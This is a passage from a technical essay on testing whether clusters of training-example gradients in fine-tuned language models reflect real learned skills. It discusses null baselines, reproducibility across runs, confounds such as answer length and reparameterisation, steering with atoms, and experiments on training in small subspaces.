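The first principal component of the random walk captures about 61 per cent of the variance and the second about 15 per cent. This is because each position is the sum of all the steps before it, so neighbouring positions are close together and the start and end are far apart. The first component therefore mostly measures how late in the walk a position comes.

The path also follows half a cosine wave along the first component and a full one along the second, so plotting the two components against each other gives a parabola that turns around halfway through the walk. A reader who expected phases of learning could easily mistake this turn for the start of a new phase.

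Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared random walks with real training. For ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million weights, the share of variance explained by each principal component generally matched that of a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger, especially near the end of training. They describe the pattern as a random walk with drift, meaning that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction. Since a random walk also produces smooth curves in the other components, only the excess in the first component needs an explanation.

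*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* applies PCA to losses on individual examples rather than to weights. When a small model learns modular addition, the resulting path turns just as the validation loss falls sharply. The tutorial doesn't compare this path with a random walk, but the fall in validation loss is independent evidence that something changed then. Without that fall, the evidence for a change would be much weaker.

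A similar null run for POLCA would shuffle the order of each example's loss changes independently before adding them up. The curves would keep their final values but lose any shared timing. If clustering and dating the shuffled curves still produced many groups with late breakthroughs, those groups would come from the running sums and the dating rule.

### A null run for coherence

Rosser's coherence scores also need a suitable baseline, and random vectors would set it too low. Two random vectors in 2.2 million dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.0007 of zero, so even the 50th-ranked atom, with a coherence of 0.084, would easily exceed that baseline.

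Real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, so unrelated documents can have larger cosines than random vectors do. A rough measure is the effective number of dimensions,

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component. If 100 components share the variance equally, the effective number is 100, whatever the number of weights. Two unrelated gradients would then typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in either direction, because the typical size is $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

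A better null run therefore uses random directions with the same covariance as the gradients, meaning that they vary by the same amount along each direction and that those variations are related in the same way. Researchers who study activations have made the same change. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed covariance-adjusted baselines after earlier work had treated every dimension alike. For some of their autoencoder baselines, Korznikov and colleagues estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens and drew random directions to match.

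A covariance table for 2.2 million weights would be far too large to store, but nobody needs to build it. Multiplying each document's gradient by a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero, then adding up the results, gives a direction with the right covariance. For Gradient Atoms, the null run could work as follows:

1. Draw 500 such directions from the rescaled gradients, one for each atom.
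2. For each direction, find the 20 documents whose rescaled gradients overlap with it most.
3. Compute their coherence from the raw gradients, as Rosser does, and record the highest of the 500 scores.
4. Repeat with new directions and rank the real scores against the recorded ones to get p-values.

The second step can raise coherence a lot even when the direction is meaningless. Suppose the effective number of dimensions is 100. The documents' cosines with a random direction would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the top 20 out of 5,000 would average about 0.3. Two documents that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction, and nothing else in common, have a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with each other. A meaningless direction would therefore score about 0.09, close to the 0.1 that 43 of Rosser's atoms exceed.

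This example simplifies the method by choosing and scoring documents in the same space. Rosser does not report how the gradients' variance is distributed, so the real baseline could be much lower or higher. The top five atoms probably beat it, because by the same reasoning a random direction would reach 0.64 only if the top documents had cosines of about 0.8 with it. The many atoms between 0.1 and 0.2 are most in doubt.

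Beating this baseline would show that dictionary learning had found tighter groups than the overall spread of the gradients explains. The result would leave open whether fine-tuning produced those groups, because the null run uses the same fine-tuned model.

### When a random direction resembles the real one

A null run can also be too strict. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this for a direction that makes Qwen3-14B, an open language model, less likely to flatter the user. To build the direction, they took pairs of examples, subtracted the model's activations for one example in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences. They then compared its effect with the effects of 320 random directions of each of three kinds, scaling every direction to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

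| Random directions | Typical cosine with the real direction | Draws with a larger effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 0.014 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Mixtures of the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Same construction, with the sign of each pair flipped at random | 0.58 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the average effect of the real direction passed the first two comparisons and failed the third. But all four random draws that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.8 with it, so their success is weak evidence that an unrelated direction would do as well. Luo and colleagues keep the negative verdict because this overlap does not by itself make the test invalid. They recommend reporting the cosines between the random directions and the real one with the p-value.

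Covariance-matched random directions for Gradient Atoms could have the same problem. The 124 documents that use the arithmetic atom also contribute to the covariance, so some random directions may point partly towards that atom. Researchers could report the cosine similarity between each random direction and the atom, then repeat the null run with the 124 documents left out of the covariance estimate. If the atom beat only the baseline without those documents, the original baseline may have contained too much of the pattern it was meant to exclude.

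### Matching groups between runs

A pattern that beats a null run may still be an accident of one analysis, because dictionary learning starts from random values and can learn different atoms each time. Rosser reports no repeated runs, although learning one dictionary took only about 15 minutes and learning ten from the same gradients would take about two and a half hours.

Atoms have no fixed order, so comparing two runs requires matching the atoms in one to those in the other. The simplest rule pairs each atom with the atom in the other run whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. This can match several atoms to the same partner. If one run had three grammar atoms and the other had only one, all three might count as found again. The Hungarian algorithm instead gives each atom its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity.

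Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one to one between pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in both the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back. About 42 per cent of some 32,000 features were shared for a small Pythia model, and 30 per cent of some 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

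A convincing description is little guarantee that another run would find the same feature. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to recognise new examples, but the closest feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it.

Later results are less bleak. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature from one run reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them, but most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. The unstable ones tended to respond to rare, superficial patterns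 such as fragments of words.

Many unstable features also came from regions of activation space that reappeared across runs, but each run divided those regions differently. Suppose one run finds four perpendicular directions, and another finds four different equal mixtures of them, with some signs reversed. Every cosine between the two sets can then be 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair passes a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional space. If Rosser's grammar atoms behaved like this, "grammar editing" might be a fair name for the whole group but not for any single atom.

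To check for this, researchers can measure how much of each atom's squared length lies in the space spanned by the other run's atoms. This measure also needs a baseline, because the 500 atoms can span up to 500 of the 6,800 dimensions, in which case a random direction would have about 7 per cent of its squared length in that space. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) likewise argues for comparing single features, groups of features and whole dictionaries.

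### New documents and new training runs

Repeating the analysis on the same gradients tests only the algorithm. To test whether a group depends on which documents were used, researchers could randomly split the 5,000 documents into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together, and learn a dictionary from each half. They could then apply both dictionaries to a third set and check whether matched atoms pick out the same documents.

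One measure of overlap is the number of documents that use both atoms divided by the number that use either. If one atom appears in 124 documents, its partner in 110 and both in 90, the overlap is 90/144, or about 0.63. Unrelated atoms this common would have an overlap of only about 0.01. More common atoms overlap more by chance, so the baseline has to account for how common the atoms are.

This check is needed even when autoencoders perform similarly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on less data can match one trained on 500 million tokens on several measures, but may not learn the same features. Features with matching directions can also differ in their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how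 many have a high cosine similarity.

The most demanding test is to repeat the fine-tuning itself. The new model has different weights, and LoRA's matrices start from different random values, so cosine may no longer be a useful measure of similarity between atoms from different runs. Document overlap still works because every run uses the same documents.

For each named atom, a report should give the number of runs, the matching rule and the share of runs in which the atom returned, with the same share for a null run. It should also give the distribution of cosines or overlaps, since a result that holds at a threshold of 0.7 might disappear at 0.8. A few runs leave considerable uncertainty about how often an atom returns. If it returns in all nine repeats, its true rate of return could still be as low as about 72 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it returns in all of 95 repeats,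 that lower limit rises to about 97 per cent.

High stability would not show that training taught the model anything, because groups that don't depend on learning could also appear in every run. For POLCA, finding the carry cluster again would not be enough, because the paper also makes a claim about when skills appear. If the drop came at step 2,000 in one training run and step 7,000 in another, the model might still learn to carry every time, but the timing would be specific to each run.

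## Ruling out wording, answer format, length and choice of coordinates

A group of examples could beat every null run and reappear in every repeat of training only because all its answers are one word long. The group would be real, stable and learned, but it would still be wrong to call it "arithmetic". Shared wording, large gradients and the choice of coordinates for the weights can mislead in the same way, so each needs its own control.

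### Answer length and format

A document's gradient adds up the gradients for the tokens in its answer, usually including a marker that ends the answer. If the answer is a single token, that marker is half of what the model has to predict. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of length 1, the end marker contributes the same gradient in every document, and all other tokens have gradients at right angles to each other. Two documents with $n$ tokens before the marker then have a cosine of

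$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The cosine is 0.5 for one-token answers, 0.09 for ten tokens and 0.02 for fifty. An addition problem and a trivia question could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 simply because both answers stop after one token. In a real model the effect would vary, and it should shrink once the model has learned when to stop.

Four of the five most coherent atoms that Rosser found are for tasks that usually have very short answers: trivia, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and labelling. Atoms for longer answers are much less coherent, scoring 0.165 for multi-sentence explanations and 0.154 for essays and paragraphs. Rosser labels bulleted and numbered lists as format atoms, and suggests that an atom named "Systematic refusal" captures how terse or verbose an answer is.

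Short answers may raise coherence, but length can't explain the whole ranking. Grammar editing comes second, at 0.672, although its answers are whole sentences, and the atom for extracting a single word from the input scores only 0.106.

The easiest control is to leave the end marker out of the loss and compute the gradients again. A more thorough control is to rerun the whole analysis on documents whose answers are all one to three tokens long. If sums still separate from trivia, answer length does not explain the separation. Answer format still could, because answers to sums are digits and trivia answers are mostly words, so the comparison should include trivia with numerical answers, such as the year of a battle.

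Researchers can also write a crude rule, such as "the answer contains only digits", and count how many of an atom's documents match it. If 120 of the 124 documents in the arithmetic atom match and few others do, the gradients provide no reason to prefer the label "arithmetic" over "numerical answer".

### Shared wording

Two word problems that both ask "How many are there altogether?" may have similar gradients because they contain the same words, whether or not the model uses addition to solve them.

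To control for this, researchers can cluster the same examples by text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and see whether the same groups appear. Sridharan and colleagues made this comparison, but with unequal numbers of clusters. A fair comparison uses the same examples, algorithm and number of clusters, and scores both sets of clusters against groups known in advance.

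Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison with losses instead of gradients in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, using an artificial reasoning task called LEGO. Each text gives one letter the value 0 or 1 and defines four more letters in a chain, each as equal to or the opposite of the one before. The definitions appear in scrambled order, followed by a question about one letter's value. The skill is that letter's position in the chain, so the fifth letter takes four more steps than the first. The texts all look alike, so their wording gives little clue to the skill.

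The researchers sorted 500 texts into five groups using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They did this ten times for each source of information.

| What the clustering used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, a general text embedding | 23.9% |
| Last token's embedding before training on the task | 24.8% |
| Average token's embedding before training on the task | 25.2% |
| Last token's embedding after training on the task | 38.4% |
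| Losses from ten training runs | 61.0% |

If the five skills were equally common, random groups would score 20 per cent, or perhaps 24 per cent if the researchers matched clusters to skills to get the highest score. The first three sources therefore did little or no better than chance. The losses did much better, which suggests that how a model learns an example can reveal a skill that the example's wording does not.

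The losses also contained far more information about training than the trained embedding, which came from a single run. Chen and colleagues trained the model ten times, each time on a different random mixture of skills, and recorded the loss on every text at 120 checkpoints in each run, which gave 1,200 numbers per text. The skills also differ in difficulty, so the loss curves may have partly sorted the texts by difficulty. Still, the table shows how a text baseline can strengthen a claim, because the losses would have added nothing if Sentence-BERT had also reached 61 per cent.

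For Gradient Atoms, the equivalent would be to embed the 5,000 documents and learn 500 atoms from the embeddings, with a penalty that again gives about 100 documents per atom. Embedding the questions and answers separately would help, because an atom might match only one of them. A keyword search, which Sindlinger and colleagues used as a baseline for influence scores, would take even less computation. If the text atoms contained the same documents as the gradient atoms, the model might still have learned arithmetic, but the gradients would provide no evidence of it beyond what the text provides.

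An atom could match an ordinary task label perfectly and still not correspond to anything the model learns separately. Chen and colleagues divided Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, by instruction type and tested which types helped the model learn which others. About 97 per cent of the possible links between types were present, roughly what they would expect from a random division. Balancing the training data across the types lowered the loss by only 0.007 on average compared with random sampling.

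### Gradient size

The dot product of two gradients is their cosine multiplied by both lengths, so an example with a very large gradient can look relevant to everything. Suppose we add an example D with gradient (30, −10) to the earlier examples A (3, 4) and B (4, 3). The dot product of A and B is 24 and that of A and D is 50, so D looks about twice as relevant to A as B does. But the cosine is 0.96 for A and B and 0.32 for A and D, so D ranks first only because its gradient is more than six times as long as B's.

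Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured how much this matters in practice. They studied explanations that justify a classifier's prediction by showing the most similar training example, and compared 14 ways of measuring similarity with three tests:

- **Model randomisation.** The ranking of training examples should change under Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights.
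- **Identical class.** The most similar training example should belong to the class the model predicted.
- **Identical subclass.** The researchers randomly merged the original classes into two new ones, so that cats and aeroplanes might both become class A, and trained the network on the new labels only. For a picture of a cat, the most similar training example should still be a cat.

The scores below are the average share of cases in which the most similar example was from the right class or subclass.

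| Measure of similarity | Class | Subclass | Randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 | Failed |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 | Failed |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Passed |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 | Passed |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 | Passed |

Replacing the dot product of gradients with their cosine raised the subclass score from 0.403 to 0.753. The score for influence functions also rose, to 0.659, when the researchers divided out the lengths of the curvature-adjusted gradients. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients for explanations of this kind.

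Examples with the same label tend to have similar gradients even in an untrained network, so the near-perfect class score is less impressive than it looks. The subclass test is more relevant to finding skills because the network never received the subclass labels. On that test, cosine similarity between gradients scored only slightly higher than cosine similarity between hidden layers, and the raw inputs scored 0.621 without any model.

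Rosser avoids the main problem by scaling every gradient to length 1 before learning the atoms and by measuring coherence with cosines. Ruis and colleagues divided their influence scores by the loss on the answer, which doesn't correct for the size of a document's gradient. A document with an unusually large gradient could therefore rank highly for several questions.

Even when documents are compared by cosine, tokens with larger gradients count for more within each document. Suppose an answer has ten tokens whose gradients are at right angles to one another, nine of length 0.1 and one of length 2. The large one accounts for 98 per cent of the squared length of the total, so the document's cosine with any other document depends mostly on that token. To check for this, researchers can scale each token's gradient to the same length before adding them up, or drop the token with the highest loss,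 and see whether the documents still group together.

The same problem arises across layers. A cosine similarity computed over the whole network gives most weight to the layers with the largest gradients, and the sizes of those gradients depend partly on the choice of coordinates, which has no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Same function, different gradients

A model that multiplies its input $x$ by two weights has the output $w_1w_2x$. Weights of (2, 3) and (6, 1) both multiply the input by 6, so the two versions give the same output for every input. But the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of the other. For an example with input 1 that calls for a higher output, the gradient is proportional to (3, 2) in the first version and (1, 6) in the second. Ranking the weights' importance by gradient size therefore gives opposite orders in the two versions.

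The two versions compute the same function, so any conclusion that changes between them cannot be about the function. Mathematicians call this kind of rewriting a change of coordinates, or reparameterisation.

In this tiny model the gradients for all examples lie along one line, so the cosines between them don't change, but in a slightly larger model they do. Let the output be $v(u_1x_1+u_2x_2)$, and take two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose outputs should both be higher. All three versions below compute the same function.

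| $v$ | $u_1,u_2$ | Gradient for the first example | Gradient for the second | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 2, 0) | (0.5, 0, 2) | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | (2, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0, 0.5) | 0.94 |

The first entry in each gradient is for $v$, which both examples use, and the other two are for $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of which only one example uses. Making $v$ smaller and the other weights larger inflates the shared entry. A researcher could therefore find almost no shared structure or a very tight group, depending on how the weights are scaled.

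In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested this on trained transformers. Each attention layer contains several heads, each of which compares tokens using one table of weights for "queries" and another for "keys". The two tables affect the output only through their product. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but it divides the query gradients by $c$ and multiplies the key gradients by $c$.

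Kim rescaled each head by a different factor between 0.125 and 10, checked that the model's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, and then ranked the heads by gradient size again. Across 66 tests on language classifiers, a median of one of the original top three heads remained in the top three. The average gradient grew by a factor of between 2 and 3.5. In one model, Kim chose scales that reversed the ranking of all 12 heads in a layer without changing any predictions. Kim also proved that suitable scales can produce any ranking.

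The ranking matters in practice because people often shrink a model by removing the heads with the smallest gradients. Kim removed 22 heads from two versions of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using each version's own ranking. The two lists differed in only four heads, but afterwards one version was right 94.84 per cent of the time and the other 50.92 per cent, close to guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 tests.

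The choice of coordinates is a particular problem for LoRA adapters, which Rosser used, because every adapter is a product of two matrices. In six trained adapters, Kim ranked the components by gradient size before and after rescaling. The top twelve components in the two rankings had a median overlap of 42 per cent for one model and 33 per cent for the other. Kim also removed the lowest-ranked quarter of components under each ranking. The removed components often differed, but the median difference in accuracy between the two pruned versions was only 0.34 percentage points for one model and zero for the other.

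### How far this threatens gradient groups

Most of the rescaling in these experiments was much stronger than anything found in ordinary models. In eight public models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to make the paired tables equal in size, and three rounds of fine-tuning one model hardly changed the balance. Even the mildest experimental range, 0.5 to 2, went well beyond that. Some compression methods deliberately rescale paired weights, which can create larger imbalances. Larger imbalances may also be common in LoRA adapters, where one matrix starts at zero and the other does not, but the survey of natural imbalance didn't include adapters.

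Kim also studied gradient sizes and component rankings, not cosines between training examples. Some results suggest that rescaling affects comparisons between examples less. When Kim ranked examples by gradient size, the order hardly changed even under strong rescaling, with an average rank correlation of 0.998. The small model above shows that cosines can change a lot, but nobody has reported how much they change in a real gradient clustering.

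The original coordinates also matter because the model was trained in them, and the effect of a training step depends on them. In the two-weight model, a step of 0.01 along the gradient raises the multiplier from 6 to 6.13 if the weights are (2, 3), and to 6.37 if they are (6, 1). So a claim about what the next step would do can reasonably depend on the coordinates, but a claim that two documents rely on the same procedure in the finished model should not.

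Rosser's method is partly protected against rescaling because it divides gradients by the square root of their curvature. If rescaling multiplies all the gradients in a module by 3, it multiplies their curvature by 9, so the division cancels the change (apart from the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$). Kim tested a simpler correction of this kind on one layer and recovered the same top three heads. The coherence score uses the raw gradients, so rescaling could leave the atoms almost unchanged and still reorder the list of the most coherent ones.

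A direct test is to multiply one matrix in each LoRA pair by 2, divide the other by 2, confirm that the outputs are the same, and run the analysis again. Researchers can also balance each pair before computing gradients, so that both versions start from the same weights. Balancing doesn't cover every case, because LoRA's components can also be mixed with one another. The gradient for the product of the two matrices stays the same under both rescaling and mixing, so it is a better basis for comparing documents, but it needs much more memory. None of these corrections makes a group meaningful. When Kim balanced the weights, both versions of a model always yielded the same heads for removal, but removing them could still ruin the model.

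### A crossed design

In ordinary training data, particular procedures tend to occur with particular topics and formats. For example, sums have numerical answers and rarely mention comets. Researchers can separate procedure, topic and format by writing documents in which each varies independently.

The first factor is the procedure, which is either adding or copying. An adding problem might begin, "One bowl holds 17 eggs and another holds 25." The copying version begins, "Two bowls hold 42 eggs altogether, 17 of them brown." Both then ask, "How many eggs are there altogether?", and the answer to both is 42. The second factor is the topic. Half of the problems are about cooking and half are about astronomy, with comets in place of eggs. The third factor is the answer format. Half of the answers are just a number, such as "42", and the rest are sentences, such as "There are 42 eggs altogether."

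This gives eight kinds of document. The most informative comparisons are between documents that share only one factor:

| What the two documents share | If gradients follow procedure | If they follow topic | If they follow format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | High | Low | Low |
| Topic only | Low | High | Low |
| Format only | Low | Low | High |
| None of the three | Low | Low | Low |

For example, a pair in the first row could consist of a cooking sum answered with a bare number and an astronomy sum answered in a sentence. The two documents in each pair should also have different numerical answers, because a shared token such as "42" would make their gradients more alike.

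Real gradients will probably reflect all three factors, so the useful result is the size of each contribution. A simple model adds them up:

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)\approx b_0+b_PP_{ij}+b_TT_{ij}+b_FF_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is 1 if documents $i$ and $j$ share a procedure and 0 if they don't, and $T_{ij}$ and $F_{ij}$ are defined the same way for topic and format. Suppose the average cosine is 0.05 for documents that share nothing, 0.15 for those that share only the procedure, 0.10 for those that share only the topic and 0.45 for those that share only the format. Sharing the procedure then adds 0.10, sharing the topic adds 0.05 and sharing the format adds 0.40. Documents that share all three would have a cosine of about 0.60, close to the 0.643 of Rosser's arithmetic atom, but the shared procedure would account for only 0.10 of that 0.60.

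The contributions may not be additive. When the answer is a sentence, the number is one token among several, so a shared procedure may affect the total gradient less than when the number is the whole answer. Computing the loss only on the number would remove most of this dilution. Researchers should also report the format effect separately for bare numbers and for sentences.

With 50 documents of each kind, there would be 400 documents and 79,800 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each document appears in 399 of them, so a test that treats them as independent would greatly exaggerate the significance. A safer test shuffles the procedure labels between whole documents, within each topic and format, and recalculates the contributions. If many documents share a sentence template, the test has to shuffle the labels between templates instead.

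Researchers can use the same 400 documents for the other controls. The opening sentences should vary widely in phrasing, and text embeddings show how much of the procedure effect comes from the differences that remain between them. Gradients from before fine-tuning show how much of the effect was already present, and gradients computed after rescaling the weights show whether it depends on the choice of coordinates. Copying is easier than adding, so researchers should also compare problems on which the model has a similar loss.

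A clear procedure effect would show that the gradients distinguish adding from copying. A null result would be harder to interpret, because Rosser's gradients cover only two attention matrices in each layer and the model may do its arithmetic elsewhere.

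## Removing directions or data to see what changes

Even if gradients distinguish adding from copying, the difference may not affect what the model does, so researchers have to intervene to find out. Adding a direction to the finished model's weights shows whether that direction can change the model's behaviour. Removing it from every update during training shows whether the model can learn the behaviour without it. Retraining the model without some of the documents shows whether it learned the behaviour from them.

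### Steering a model with atoms

Rosser tested five atoms by adding them to the weights. An atom is a list of 6,800 numbers, so Rosser first converted each one back into a change to all 2.2 million trainable weights, then moved the fine-tuned model along it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta\pm\alpha v$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the fine-tuned weights, $v$ for the converted atom and $\alpha$ for the strength. Using five strengths from 0.5 to 10, each with both signs, gave ten altered models for each atom. Each model answered 100 questions written for that atom, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and about 40 were neutral. The answers were scored by matching simple text patterns. For example, an answer counted as a bulleted list if at least two lines started with a dash, an asterisk or a bullet.

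| Atom | Coherence | Original model | Highest of ten settings | Lowest of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code generation | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no classification | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Systematic refusal | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

"Refusal" here means asking the user for missing input, with replies such as "Please provide the input".

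The last two columns give the most extreme of ten results, which exaggerates small effects. With 100 questions and a true rate of 50 per cent, the measured rate typically varies by about 5 percentage points. If the ten altered models behaved like the original and their errors were independent, the highest of the ten measured rates would still be nearly 8 points above the true rate on average. The real errors are probably smaller, because all the models answered the same questions. Even so, the rises of 1 point for numbered lists and 5 points for refusal are too small to count as effects.

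The rise of 61 points for bulleted lists is far too large to be luck, and it grew steadily with the strength. But even if every question that invited a list got one, at least 34 of the 40 or so neutral questions must have got one too. The atom seems to make the model write lists almost regardless of the question, even when a list isn't useful.

Rosser tried both signs because dictionary learning assigns them arbitrarily. However, flipping an atom's sign also flips the signs of its amounts in the documents. Responses like those in an atom's documents should become more likely when the weights move along the atom if most of the amounts are positive, or in the opposite direction if most are negative. Researchers could therefore predict the sign before the test, which would halve the number of settings and make a lucky success less likely.

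None of the five tests measured a procedure, meaning a way of working something out. The patterns check the form of an answer, and Rosser concedes that they measure surface formatting. The arithmetic and grammar atoms, which have more ambitious names, were not among the five. A test of the arithmetic atom would measure accuracy on new sums and on other questions with short numerical answers.

An atom's coherence was also a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. The bulleted-list atom had the largest effect but barely passed the 0.1 mark for coherence, while the yes/no atom was one of the five most coherent and raised its behaviour by only 12 points. Rosser suggests that the effect also depends on how strongly the model already tends towards the behaviour. An auditor who examined only the most coherent atoms could miss the ones that change the model most.

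### Damage and the random-vector control

Four of the five behaviours fell to 8 per cent or less at some setting. Rosser suggests that suppressing a behaviour may require disrupting only one pathway, while amplifying it means competing with many alternatives. A simpler explanation is that large enough changes to the weights break any language model, and a broken model rarely starts its answer with "Yes" or asks for missing input. Matching text patterns would count this as suppression. Rosser notes that the model loses coherence at high strengths of the yes/no atom, so the drop from 39 per cent to zero may be weak evidence about yes/no questions.

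Some of the suppression looks different. At strength 5, the model with the refusal atom answered "Okay." to instructions that lacked content, which is unhelpful but coherent. To separate such effects from damage, researchers need to know what an arbitrary change of equal size would do, but Rosser reports no comparison with random vectors.

Equal length alone would be too weak a match. Near a minimum, moving a distance $s$ along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by roughly

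$$\frac{1}{2}hs^2$$

With $s=0.1$, the loss rises by 0.5 if the curvature is 100 but only by 0.005 if it is 1. Almost all of a random vector in 2.2 million dimensions lies along directions of low curvature, while the atoms lie entirely within the 50 leading curvature directions of each module. A random vector of the same length would probably raise the loss much less, and the atom would look special only because it points in a direction of high curvature.

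A fairer control would draw random directions from the same 6,800 dimensions and convert them to weights in the same way. Researchers would then scale each one until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the atom does, as Luo and colleagues did with activations. Each random direction should get the same choice of ten settings as the atom. With 19 random directions, this takes 19,000 answers per atom, and an atom that beats all 19 has a p-value of 0.05.

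Even then, the effect might not be specific to the named behaviour. To check, researchers could try every atom on every set of questions. If the code atom suppressed yes/no answers as much as the yes/no atom did, the steering test would give little support for the name "yes/no classification".

A specific effect would still leave open whether fine-tuning taught the behaviour, because adding a direction can trigger an ability that the model already had. Researchers could instead measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights along the atom and undo only that movement:

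$$\theta'=\theta-\big(v\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)\big)\,v$$

where $\theta_0$ is the weights before fine-tuning and $v$ has length 1. The size of this step comes from the training run, so nobody has to search for the most impressive setting. If the model then went back to writing lists as often as it did before fine-tuning, the movement along the atom would be a good explanation of the change.

### The claim that training happens in a small subspace

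Undoing a change to a network's weights after training doesn't show what would have happened if the change had been prevented, because training might have reached the same result another way. Researchers have tested this by removing directions from each update during training. The best-known experiments responded to a claim about image classifiers that had seemed to follow almost directly from the classifiers' gradients.

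Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, started from the earlier finding that a classifier has about as many directions of very high curvature as it has classes. For ten kinds of object, there are about ten such directions among perhaps millions. They measured the share of the gradient that lay in this small subspace:

$$f_{\text{top}}=\frac{|g_{\text{top}}|^2}{|g|^2}$$

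The share started low and rose close to 1 early in training. The subspace then changed little over hundreds of steps, while the next ten directions by curvature kept changing.

Gur-Ari and colleagues reasoned that a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient $g$ lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon|g|^2$. If nearly all of the gradient lies in ten directions, a step along those ten alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. They suggested that training might therefore happen mostly within a tiny, slowly changing subspace, and noted that this assumes the first-order estimate is accurate.

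One of their own results is a reason to interpret the pattern cautiously. They used a second measure of alignment with steep directions, which is close to 1 when the gradient lies mostly within those directions. A small network trained on handwritten digits scored about 0.96 with the correct labels and 0.86 with random ones. With random labels, the network could only memorize which label went with which picture, yet its gradient still concentrated in steep directions.

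Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the claim by intervention. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a network, using a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient at each step. They trained small networks on 5,000 digits, 5,000 photographs and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length lay in the dominant subspace, they split each update into two parts:

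$$g=Pg+(I-P)g$$

The first term keeps only the dominant directions, and the second keeps everything else. When the networks were trained with only the first term, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Using only the second term reduced the loss as fast as ordinary training, even though it discarded most of every update. The networks still had plenty to learn when the split was made, since accuracy was about 53 per cent on the photographs and 69 per cent on the film reviews.

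A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Song and colleagues used the loss

$$L=\frac{1}{2}(1000x^2+y^2)$$

which is a valley with steep walls along $x$ and a gently sloping floor along $y$. At $x=0.01$ and $y=0.5$, the slope is 10 along $x$ and 0.5 along $y$, so 99.9 per cent of the gradient's length lies along $x$. Yet $x$ contributes only 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.125 from $y$. Training along $x$ alone can remove the 0.05 and then has nowhere to go.

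In ordinary training, random batches keep pushing the weights off the valley floor. In the same example, one step from $x=0$ and $y=0.5$ moves $x$ by 0.005, which puts more than 99 per cent of the gradient along $x$ again. Most of each update corrects the noise from previous updates, and the small remainder makes the lasting progress.

If this explanation is right, the alignment should disappear without batch noise. It disappeared almost at once when training switched to using all the data at every step, and it came back when training returned to small batches. With large step sizes, the gradient aligned with the dominant directions even without batch noise, because the weights bounced between the walls of the valley. In that case too, updates along the dominant directions alone did not lower the loss.

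A direction can therefore contain nearly all of the gradient but contribute almost nothing to lasting progress. This seriously weakens any argument that infers what the model learned directly from the largest pattern in the gradients. The experiments used small datasets and measured training loss, so the same split may not appear when fine-tuning a large language model.

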